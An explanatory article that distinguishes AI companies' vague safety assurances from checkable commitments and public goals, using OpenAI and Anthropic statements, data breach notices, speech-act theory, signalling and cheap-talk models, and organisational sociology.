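# Safety assurances in AI company public relations

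## What a safety assurance is and where the wording comes from

AI companies regularly say in public that safety matters to them. These statements tend to follow accidents, lawsuits, resignations or letters from officials, and their wording varies little. One example comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a departing head of one of its safety teams, criticised the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered him in a note on X on 18 May, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts. The last paragraph of the note, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints in full, includes the words "we take our role here very seriously".

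In the second example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI on 5 September 2025 about the dangers of ChatGPT for children and teenagers. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied in a statement: "Safety is our highest priority" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, Associated Press).

Nobody outside OpenAI could show that either sentence is true or false. Outsiders can't measure how seriously two executives take their role, and "highest priority" would mean something definite only if the company also said what it would give up for safety when the two conflict. (The 2024 note does a little of this. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "ok" if safety work delayed releases, but not by how much or on what test.) A sentence of this kind is an assurance, a statement in which a company reports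 its attitude or values and names no act that an outsider could check. A company can publish such a statement whether or not it means it, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the company is sincere.

Unlike an assurance, a commitment is a company's statement that it will do or not do something specific, so people can later check whether it kept its word. Companies often make both together. O'Brien and Beaty also reported that, in the same week as Taylor's statement, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls, including a way to notify parents when ChatGPT detects that their teenager is in acute distress. Parents can check whether that feature exists.

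A public goal falls between an assurance and a commitment. It is a target that a company announces and promises to report on but does not promise to meet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards they call for. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and built it on if-then promises. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company should put stricter safeguards in place. OpenAI, with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). These policies were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers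 of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

Successive versions of Anthropic's scaling policy show the difference between a commitment and a public goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of February 2026, added a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of plans for security and related work. Anthropic wrote of these plans, "Rather than being hard commitments, these are public goals", and said it would openly grade its progress towards them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the distinction.

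One of the goals is for Anthropic to develop a method of attacking its own systems, probably in large part automated, that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting them. Anthropic breaks no promise if it tries and falls short, but it does if it never publishes a grade. The same policy still contains commitments in the full sense. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, lists several that hold whatever competitors do, including keeping at least the existing level of protection once models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A single document can contain assurances, commitments and public goals within a few pages, so a reader has to sort them sentence by sentence.

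### Where assurances appear and who hears them

Both OpenAI examples come from replies to critics and reporters. Companies also give assurances in notices and letters after an incident. The Next Web (2026) reported that Altman wrote to the community of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in April 2026, and his readers included bereaved families. Testimony gives a company more room to describe its safety work. Altman's written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023, which OpenAI published as *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, has separate headings for safety practices, children's safety and continuing improvements to the company's approach. Product launches also include safety language. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page listed the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, alongside a tool for stopping AI workloads and an update on violence prevention.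 In the launch title, OpenAI promised progress on "aligned" agents, meaning agents that act as their makers intend.

A post on X or a quotation in a wire story reaches several audiences at once, in the same words, and each has different stakes. Users want to know whether a product is safe for them or their children. Families of victims want an account of what went wrong. Employees compare the public statement with what they see at work, and some dispute it, as Leike did when he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Regulators may control something the company needs. When Taylor made his statement, OpenAI was seeking approval for a new corporate structure from the same two attorneys general whose letter he was answering. Investors also pay attention, especially when a company plans to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI did until it postponed the listing in September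 2026. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported the postponement along with the two chief executives' appeal for caution.

### The formula in data breach notices

Years before ChatGPT existed, "we take your security seriously" was a stock line in organisations' letters telling people that their personal data had been stolen or exposed. An Engadget column from November 2015, *'We take your security seriously'*, collected examples. The US tax agency said it took the security of taxpayer data "extremely seriously" after thieves used its website to get the tax forms of 330,000 people. The health insurer Anthem said it took "info security seriously" after a breach of 80 million records. eBay said it took security "very seriously" after a breach of 145 million records, and the credit bureau Experian said the same about privacy after a breach affecting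 15 million people. Altman and Brockman's sentence follows the same pattern, with "our role here" as the thing taken seriously.

The phrase is surely older than any of these letters, and nothing ties OpenAI's sentence to a breach notice in particular. The notices are useful because they form a record in which people can count how often the phrase appears. Every US state requires organisations to tell people about breaches of their personal information, and a few states put the letters online. In California, an organisation that sends a notice to more than 500 residents must also give the state a sample copy, which the state publishes in the California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches*.

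For *Stop Saying, 'We Take Your Privacy and Security Seriously'*, published by the news site TechCrunch on 17 February 2019, Zack Whittaker downloaded the data breach notices on the California list, turned them into searchable text and looked for the line in the title. About a third of 285 notices contained some version of it. A TechCrunch article of May 2020, reprinted by IPS News as *How to decode a data breach notice*, gives the figure as a third of all notices filed in California in 2019. That cannot be right, since the original appeared in February of that year. Whittaker does not give the period the 285 notices cover or list the variants that counted as a match.

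The number is rough, but it shows that the line was common but optional, since about two-thirds of the notices omitted it. Whittaker went further, concluding that most companies do not care about their customers' privacy and use the phrase because they "don't know what to do next". Counting how often a phrase appears cannot confirm or refute that conclusion.

*You ‘Might’ Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) is a more careful study of the same kind of letter, and it covers everything around the stock line. The researchers started with all 548 notices in Maryland's public database for the first half of 2018, removed duplicates and files with no letter to consumers, and drew 161 at random from the remaining 326. Almost all were letters sent by post. The researchers ran standard readability formulas on each text and coded the content by hand, after checking on a subset of 20 that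 three people working separately assigned much the same codes.

The letters were hard to read. Their median score was about 47 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives higher scores to texts with shorter words and sentences, and 97 per cent of them rated as "difficult" or "fairly difficult". The median letter had 1,575 words, which takes about six minutes to read. In 112 of the 161 letters (70 per cent), words such as "may" or "potentially" left it unclear whether the breach had affected the recipient, and only 22 letters stated outright that it had. A partly overlapping group of 64 letters (40 per cent) used a "no evidence" line, telling the recipient that the company knew of no misuse of the data. In 31 letters that line was itself hedged. One firm, for example, wrote that it had no evidence that the data "has been or is likely to be misused".

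Zou and colleagues also compared the letters with the requirements of Maryland law. The law requires a company to name the types of data exposed, and 94 per cent of the letters did. It does not require the date of the breach or the date of its discovery, and each date was missing from roughly a third of the letters. The researchers take this as a sign that legal requirements shape what companies disclose. That is plausible but does not fully explain the results, because 93 per cent of the letters gave the cause of the breach, which the law also does not require. Perhaps companies find it easier to admit a cause such as phishing than to give a date, from which a customer can work out how long the company took to notice the breach and write to them.

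Templates also shape the letters. Of the 106 letters with section headings, 100 followed the wording and order that California prescribes, even though the letters were on file in Maryland. None of the prescribed headings ("What Happened", "What We Are Doing" and so on) requires a statement about the company's attitude to security, so companies that include one do so by choice.

The effect of this wording on readers is less certain. Someone who learns that a breach "may" have "potentially" involved their card number has little basis for deciding whether to freeze their credit. Someone who reads that there is no evidence of misuse may take it to mean that there is no risk, though the thief could still use the data later. Zou and colleagues expect such wording to make people underestimate the danger and do nothing, based on research into privacy policies and on their own earlier interviews about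 the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, in which people said that the hedges confused them. The 2019 study did not test readers. It also did not count the "seriously" line, so its figures do not show whether the letters that had it hedged more than the others. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that writes "may have been affected" sometimes does not know, in which case the phrase is accurate. But an evasive firm would write the same thing, so the recipient cannot tell the two apart from the wording.

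### Greenwashing, ethics washing and safetywashing

Calling a sentence an assurance describes its wording without accusing anyone. Critics of corporate communication also use harsher terms to allege a gap between what a company says and what it does, so applying these terms requires evidence about conduct as well as language. Greenwashing, the oldest of these terms and the model for the rest, means communication that makes a company's environmental conduct look better than it is.

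The next term, ethics washing, means using ethical principles, boards or language for the sake of reputation or to avert regulation, with little effect on conduct. Critics were applying the idea to AI by 2019. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites two of them with inside experience: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT. Ochigame described talk of "ethical AI" as part of an industry effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. The paper defines ethics washing partly by its purpose of escaping scrutiny and regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, instead emphasizes function, describing cases where ethics serves as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The second version is easier for outsiders to apply because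 they do not have to prove a motive.

Safetywashing, the newest of the three, means presenting a company or its work as contributing more to AI safety than it does. The word was in use by July 2022, when Scholl (2022) published a post titled *Safetywashing* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) compared the practice to greenwashing and warned that companies which exaggerate their commitment to safety can create a false sense of security and make genuine efforts harder to identify. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a narrower, technical sense, for research that presents gains in a model's general capabilities as gains in safety. This can happen when a test labelled "safety" mostly measures how capable the model is.

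## How to tell an assurance from a commitment

Philosophers of language call "we care about safety" and "we will publish the results in March" different speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or apologising. The philosopher J. L. Austin made speech acts a subject of study in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, every speech act has a content, which is what the words describe, and a force, which is how the speaker means the hearer to take them. "You'll be more punctual in the future" has a single content, but it could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

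John Searle sorted speech acts into five classes, three of which matter for company statements. In an assertive, the speaker presents something as true. In an expressive, the speaker conveys a feeling or attitude, as when thanking, apologising or offering condolences. In a commissive, the speaker takes on an obligation to act, and a promise is the standard case.

Bret Taylor's reply to the attorneys general in September 2025 contains all three kinds of statement. "We are heartbroken by these tragedies" is an expressive. His remark that ChatGPT directs people in crisis to helplines is an assertive, and anyone with an account can test it. "We will soon introduce" parental controls is a commissive, though "soon" is a loose deadline. "Safety is our highest priority" is phrased as an assertive, but it describes the company's own values, so in practice it works much like an expressive.

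"We take safety seriously" reports a state of mind. The report could be false, and a leaked email might show that executives thought safety a nuisance on the day they said it. But no later event can show that the company broke its word, because it never said it would do anything. It can repeat the sentence after an accident without contradicting itself. "We will publish the test results by 1 March" is a commitment, because anyone can check on 2 March whether the company has published them.

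According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still made a promise. Readers can therefore hold a company to a promise without knowing what its executives were thinking, but they can check an assurance only against that thinking.

A sentence can have the form of a promise and almost no content. "We will" can also introduce a plan rather than a promise. A summary table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, puts the words "We will" above the company's plan to attack its own systems more effectively than its bug bounty does. A footnote describes that column as a summary of "commitments". Someone who read only the table would take the plan for a promise, but it is one of Anthropic's public goals.

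### A test in seven parts

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on eight voluntary commitments that the US government obtained in 2023. The commitments were too vague to score directly because the text did not provide "decidable criteria" for whether a company had done what it said, so Wang, Huang and colleagues had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They recommend that future commitments state a goal and the evidence that would show completion, suit the particular company, and allow the public to verify them.

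Readers can extend that advice by checking a statement for seven things: a specific act, a trigger or deadline, a measure of completion, a responsible person or body, an outsider who can check compliance, a consequence for breach, and limits on changing the terms.

A specified act is something the company will or won't do, such as publishing a document, pausing a training run or deleting data. "Prioritise", "empower" and "support" don't qualify on their own, because almost any conduct fits them.

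A trigger or deadline fixes when the company has to act. Without one, a company that has done nothing can always say that it is about to. *ESGPT* (2026), a project on language models for sustainability reports, separately labels when a promise can be verified. The labels run from "Already" to "More than 5 years", with another for passages that contain no promise. AI companies often use triggers in place of dates. In 2023 Anthropic said it would test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), and also every three months.

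The measure of completion is the standard for deciding whether a company has done enough. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once safeguards were in place. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to release highly capable models until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The old rule was hardly independent, since OpenAI assigned the scores itself, but readers could compare a published score with a published limit, which they cannot do with "sufficiently".

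When a company names a person or body responsible for a promise, somebody has to answer for it. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023 and required its holder to report to the board every quarter, including on anything the company had failed to do. But a named body may have little power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

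Whether an outsider can check a claim depends mostly on its subject. Anyone can see a new setting in an app, but nobody outside a company can see how it guards its servers unless the company reports on it. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, so a score of zero could mean that a company had not acted or that it had not published evidence of what it did. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), a study of 1,000 claims from 50 companies' stock market filings, also warns against treating missing evidence as documented failure. It predicts that annual reports will leave out the most evidence on claims about culture and mission. Safety assurances are largely claims of this type.

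A company that breaks a commitment might face a fine, a lost contract or public embarrassment. Voluntary commitments carry no legal penalty, but companies now make some promises in legally required documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet rules in California and the European Union, so breaking a promise in it may have worse consequences for the company than breaking one in a blog post.

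Limits on rewriting matter because a company that makes a promise to the public usually controls the text. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but a company that has made a promise to everybody has no one to ask. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic can change the terms only with the approval of its board, which must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic must also publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect and record the differences. These limits are procedural, so the board can still approve any change.

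Only some of the seven parts are essential. To count as a commitment, a sentence must state an act, with enough detail about timing and measurement to determine later whether the company performed it. Without these, it is an assurance, even if its main verb is "commit". A named officer and an outside check make it more likely that someone will discover a breach, while a penalty and limits on rewriting the commitment make it harder for the company to ignore one.

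### Five sentences compared

The table below applies the test to Taylor's sentence and four others. One is from the 2023 White House text, in which "companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Another is from Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which the company undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The third, from Anthropic's 2026 policy, is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". A Risk Report is the company's account of the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The last is from *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), in which OpenAI wrote that within a month parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, control how ChatGPT responds, switch off features such as memory, and receive alerts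 about acute distress.

| Part of the test | "Safety is our highest priority" | "Empowering trust and safety teams" | Pause clause, 2023 | Risk Reports, 2026 | Parental controls, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified act | No | Barely: many acts would fit | Yes: pause or delay | Yes: publish a report | Yes: four functions |
| Trigger or deadline | No | No | Yes: models outrun safeguards | Yes: three to six months | Yes: one month |
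| Measure of completion | No | No | Partly: later danger levels undefined | Mostly: list of required contents | Mostly: no standard for accuracy of alerts |
| Responsible person or body | No | No: "companies" | Yes: Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No: the company as a whole |
| Outsider able to check | No | No | Hardly: training happens in private | Yes for the date, partly for the contents | Yes: any parent with an account |
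| Cost for breach | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Limits on rewriting | Nothing to rewrite | Partly: text not in one company's hands | Partly: board approval, prior publication | Partly: board approval, public changelog | None stated |
| Result | Assurance | Assurance | Commitment | Commitment | Commitment |

The White House sentence contains the word "commit" but does not qualify as a commitment, because a company could "empower" a safety team by hiring more people, by giving it a veto over launches or by promoting its manager. A company that halved the team could say that the remaining half had more authority. Wang and colleagues reworded the sentence as a question to make their indicator, and worked out specific scoring criteria as they went along. A text that several parties share can also change. When eight more companies signed in September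 2023, the White House changed which models the text covered, from those more powerful than anything in the industry to those more powerful than the signing company's own best.

Anthropic's pause clause is much more demanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes it as perhaps the most notable aspect of the whole policy. Anthropic set its warning tests to go off somewhat before a model became dangerous, and Anthropic laid out what would happen next:

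1. If the safeguards for the next level of danger were ready, the company would switch them on and carry on training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the risk.
3. If the study showed that the test had been too cautious, the company would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and built the safeguards against theft and escape.
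5. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

For all this detail, an outsider would have struggled to catch a breach. Anthropic itself judged whether a test had been too cautious, and it undertook to share test results only "where possible". It also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, after consulting governments. (In 2026 Anthropic replaced the clause with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do.)

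The Risk Report promise is easier to check but matters less, because publishing a report doesn't make a model safer in the way that a pause might. Readers can compare publication dates and see whether a report covers the required topics, including the overall level of risk and any changes in safeguards since the last report, but they can't see what Anthropic has redacted. Version 3.0 required an outside review when a report covered models that could dramatically speed up AI research and was too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the company must also arrange a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may be private. In version 3.4, Anthropic kept the interval of three to six months between reports and added a duty to disclose the existence of each redaction.

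OpenAI's pledge of parental controls is the plainest of the five, and *Introducing parental controls* later announced that they were available to all users. Parents could confirm that without OpenAI's help, although they had no way to learn how often the alerts miss a teenager in distress. The September post also describes a 120-day effort to launch "as many of these improvements as possible this year". That wording is looser, because even launching none of them would not clearly break it.

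None of the five sentences states a consequence for breaking it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) use a stricter method that gives such gaps more weight. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, they sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that it does not demand the evaluation of any risk, partly because the chief executive can bypass the safety group, and they point out that the framework is materially a PDF file. They count a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and probably no voluntary policy would meet that standard. The method is good for showing how little holds a company to its text, but it is less useful for telling "pause training" from "empower teams", since neither would count as a demand.

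### Wording that blurs the line

Most sentences in company policies are harder to classify than those in the table, and much of the difficulty comes from a few habits of wording.

The most common assurance that sounds like a commitment is "committed to" followed by a value. "We commit to publish" is a promise, but in "we are committed to safety" the word "committed" describes an attitude, as "devoted" would. Taylor said that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing the concerns of the attorneys general. OpenAI wrote in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments" it had made at earlier summits, which is an assurance about commitments. Anthropic's 2023 policy also includes "we remain committed to data privacy" in the middle of a precise commitment to keep records for at least 30 days.

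A company that says "we aim to", or something similar, is promising effort rather than a result. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would "aim to minimize redactions" and "work toward a practice" of outside review. A critic could show that Anthropic broke these promises only by proving that it had not tried.

Phrases such as "where appropriate" let a company decide when to do what it has said it will do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" and updates its reports on models "as appropriate". The word "may" commits the company to even less. OpenAI writes, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it was already free to do.

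Passive sentences can leave out who has to act. In the same document, potential safety incidents are "triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate", and a model "may be approved" for further development. Neither sentence identifies who investigates or approves. Part of this is ordinary bureaucratic style, and other passages of the framework name responsible bodies, so a reader should check the rest of it before concluding that nobody has the job.

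Both OpenAI and Anthropic call their safety frameworks "living" documents, meaning that the terms will change. How much this weakens a promise depends on the rules for changing them. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, so outsiders might rely for up to 30 days on terms that OpenAI has already replaced. Anthropic's rule is to publish changes on or before the date they take effect, which prevents this delay.

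Some statements fall between an assurance and a commitment. In a statement calling for national AI safety rules, OpenAI wrote that if it could not meet "certain safety bars without slowing down capability growth, we should prioritize the former". This is closer to a commitment than "highest priority" because OpenAI specifies what it would slow down. But "should" is weaker than "will", and the sentence does not identify the bars.

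Linguists have described similar devices in apologies. Zohar Kampf's *Public (Non-) Apologies* (2009) examines how Israeli public figures used the form of an apology while playing down their own responsibility. A speaker can leave the offence vague or omit the person who committed it. Omitting the actor from a safety policy has the same effect, because the audience gets the type of sentence it expects but nobody in particular is answerable. Kampf was writing about blame for past acts, though, and a company describing future procedures may have less to hide.

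Vagueness can also have a more charitable explanation. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that being clear is not always best for an organisation. What he called strategic ambiguity lets people who disagree about details work towards the same stated goal, leaves the organisation room to change course, and makes it easier to deny a particular reading later. "Safety is our highest priority" could serve all three purposes inside an AI company. For example, a researcher who wants slower releases and a product manager who wants faster ones can both agree with it. Eisenberg's argument is theoretical and does not establish which of these purposes a given company has, but it does mean that vague wording is poor evidence of an intention to deceive.

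### Objections to the test

A precise promise can be trivial. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It would keep this promise even if it decided against an update every time. It also lists circumstances in which it will consider an update unnecessary, such as when it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Anthropic recognised this problem in 2023, when it distinguished between a model that withstands red-teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave, and "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

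The objection is right, and it limits what the test can be used for. The test shows whether people can check a promise, not whether the promise is worth having. Its worth depends on what the company would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues want companies to report on this by explaining how the commitments they signed changed their conduct.

A vague statement can also be sincere, and companies sometimes do what they have carefully avoided promising. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its non-binding goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Such cases don't invalidate the test, because it applies to wording rather than motive. They do count against critics who misuse it, as is common, by concluding from a statement without a commitment that the company does not care.

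The most serious objection is that precision may be unwise while the science is unsettled. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had improved the results. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. Its 2023 policy also called for a sixfold safety margin between the warning tests and real danger, but its methods could not measure that margin with confidence.

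Thresholds for dangerous abilities have been even harder to apply. Anthropic wrote that by 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that automates research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

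The objection largely succeeds against the third part of the test. A company that fixes an exact threshold too early may end up bound to a number that measures nothing useful, and outsiders would be wrong to prefer that number to an honest "we don't know yet". But the objection applies only to promises about what a model can do or how safe it is. A company doesn't need settled science to say who will make a decision, when it will publish its reasons, or how much notice it will give before changing the rules. Promises about procedure are the most likely to be trivial, however, so a company that falls back on them gives up some substance. Also, the evidence that Anthropic's thresholds were unworkable comes mainly from Anthropic, which had its own reasons to want more flexibility.

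## Why companies make statements that bind them to little

Companies don't have to say that they take safety seriously. About two-thirds of the breach notices on California's list omitted the line, so the companies that use it presumably expect to gain something. They are vague partly because a vague sentence is harder to sue over. Economists and sociologists have offered other explanations, and they disagree about whether such statements do any harm.

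### Signals that cost something

Outsiders can't see how a company weighs safety against launch dates. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains when an applicant's actions can solve it.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Any worker can first get an education, which does not make them more productive. Counting effort and time as well as money, y units of education cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

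A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than 1 whenever y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 whenever y* is below 2. Any education requirement y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. At 1.5, for example, education would leave the less productive worker with 0.5 and the more productive one with 1.25.

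A costly signal works only when it costs less for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. If education cost both groups y/2, everyone would meet a requirement of 1.5 and the employer would learn nothing.

Many expensive safety gestures don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A company that has raised billions can pay for a large safety team whatever its priorities are. Letting outsiders test a model before release is a better signal, since a company that expects its model to pass has less to fear than one that expects it to fail. Postponing a finished product may also work, if a careful company values what it learns during the delay more than a careless one does.

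Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the cost to the more productive workers, but the employer learns nothing new. An AI company could likewise spend heavily to prove its good intentions without making any product safer.

Spence limited the argument to people who, like most job seekers, enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies address the same audiences repeatedly, so fear of losing their reputation might keep them honest even when a false claim is as easy to make as a true one. But this fear works only if listeners can later discover that a statement was false, so reputation protects the public better against broken commitments than against assurances too vague to be proven false.

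### How far an assurance should move a listener

A listener can learn little from a safety assurance that almost any firm would issue. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener thinks it 50 per cent likely that a firm puts safety before launch dates. Of the firms that do, 98 per cent would issue the assurance, and so would 95 per cent of the firms that don't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, hearing the assurance should raise the listener's estimate only to about 51 per cent.

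Suppose 100 firms put safety first and 100 do not. If 98 of the first group and 95 of the second issue the same assurance, the chance that a firm issuing it puts safety first is 98/193, or about 50.8 per cent. If 60 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second would take some costly step, the chance that a firm taking it puts safety first is 60/75, or 80 per cent.

| What the listener observes | Share of firms that put safety first | Share of other firms | Estimate afterwards |
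|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 98% | 95% | 50.8% |
| No assurance | 2% | 5% | 28.6% |
| Costly step | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| No costly step | 40% | 85% | 32% |

The result depends on the ratio of the two shares, which is about 1.03 for the assurance and 4 for the costly step. Even if each assurance were independent evidence, a listener would need 45 of them to go from 50 to 80 per cent. In practice they are not independent, because a press office can repeat a sentence whatever has happened since it last used it.

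The second row suggests why firms keep issuing a statement that hardly helps them. A firm that omits the assurance looks worse, but only when almost every other firm gives it. Most companies left it out of their breach notices, so a reader could infer much less from its absence there.

The listener's starting point matters too. Someone who is initially 10 per cent confident that a company prioritises safety moves only to about 10.3 per cent after the assurance and 31 per cent after the costly step. So a sceptic and a supporter can watch a company take the same costly step, update correctly, and still disagree about the company. The real shares for AI companies are unknown because nobody can sort the companies by their true priorities and count them.

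### When cheap talk still informs

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and isn't bound by it. Such a message can still carry information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains this with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding one.

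In the first version, Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability were high and would struggle in the demanding one if it were low. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better, and she wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

An AI company can be in either position. A company that warns a hospital that its model makes mistakes with drug doses is like Sally in the first version, because an accident would hurt both the company and the hospital. Bret Taylor's "highest priority" statement in 2025 was closer to the second version, because OpenAI wanted the attorneys general to approve its new structure and presumably would have wanted that whether or not safety came first.

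Full disclosure is possible when both sides want the same thing, but if one side's gain is the other's loss, talk leaves them no better off than meaningless noise would (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, 2024). Most relationships lie between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of these intermediate cases. In its model, the informed side reports only a range in which the truth lies, and under some further assumptions it can convey more as the two sides' interests get closer.

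Another example with invented figures shows why a company can honestly send a rough message when it can't honestly send a precise one. Suppose a company's level of safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants to give the company exactly as much trust as it deserves, while the company wants 0.1 more. It doesn't want unlimited trust, because customers would then use its product for work it can't handle. If the company could name an exact number, it would add 0.1. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add 0.2, and the numbers would lose their meaning.

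If the company has only two messages, "we have serious problems" and "we are in good shape", it can stop exaggerating. Suppose it admits to problems whenever its level is below 0.3. The public knows this, so it sets its trust at the average level for the range, which is 0.15 after the bad message and 0.65 after the good one. A company at 0.25 would like trust of 0.35. The bad message leaves trust 0.20 too low, but the good one would leave it 0.30 too high, so the company tells the truth.

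In general, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2b, where b is the extra trust the company wants. As b rises to 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the company's statements convey no information. If b is 0.05, three messages become possible.

Imprecision is therefore compatible with honesty, as Eisenberg argued about ambiguity on other grounds. But the example works only because the company sometimes sends the bad message. If it says "we take safety seriously" in good times and bad, the statement carries no information. Companies do occasionally send the bad message, as Anthropic did when it wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that its models' biological risk was low.

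Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore what speakers say, so speakers have no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin consider that outcome absurd when people share a language and have some interests in common. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory implies. A listener who ignores every company statement will sometimes miss a true warning.

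### Talk for one audience and action for another

In the economic models, a company is a single speaker with a single aim. Sociologists of organisations start instead with the many groups a company has to satisfy.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many offices and policies because laws, professions and public opinion expect them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and resources. But the expected rules are general, while the work varies from case to case, so following them closely can get in the way of the work.

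The organisation could refuse the rules and lose support. It could admit that it ignores them, which would undermine its standing, or promise to reform, which would imply that its present arrangements are no good. Meyer and Rowan thought that many organisations avoid these options by decoupling, which means keeping a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice. The policy stays in place, staff do what the work seems to require, and nobody checks very closely whether the two match.

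They expected decoupling mainly where methods are uncertain and results are hard to judge, such as in schools and research units. Goals there become vague. For example, they wrote that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". AI safety work fits this description well, since researchers disagree about which methods work and a good result may be an accident that never happens.

Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations of this type make elaborate displays of confidence and good faith and try to minimise inspection. Outsiders often cooperate, because accepting an organisation's credentials is easier than examining its work. None of this has to be fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who take part in the displays also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, so the displays may be the best way to get them to make an effort.

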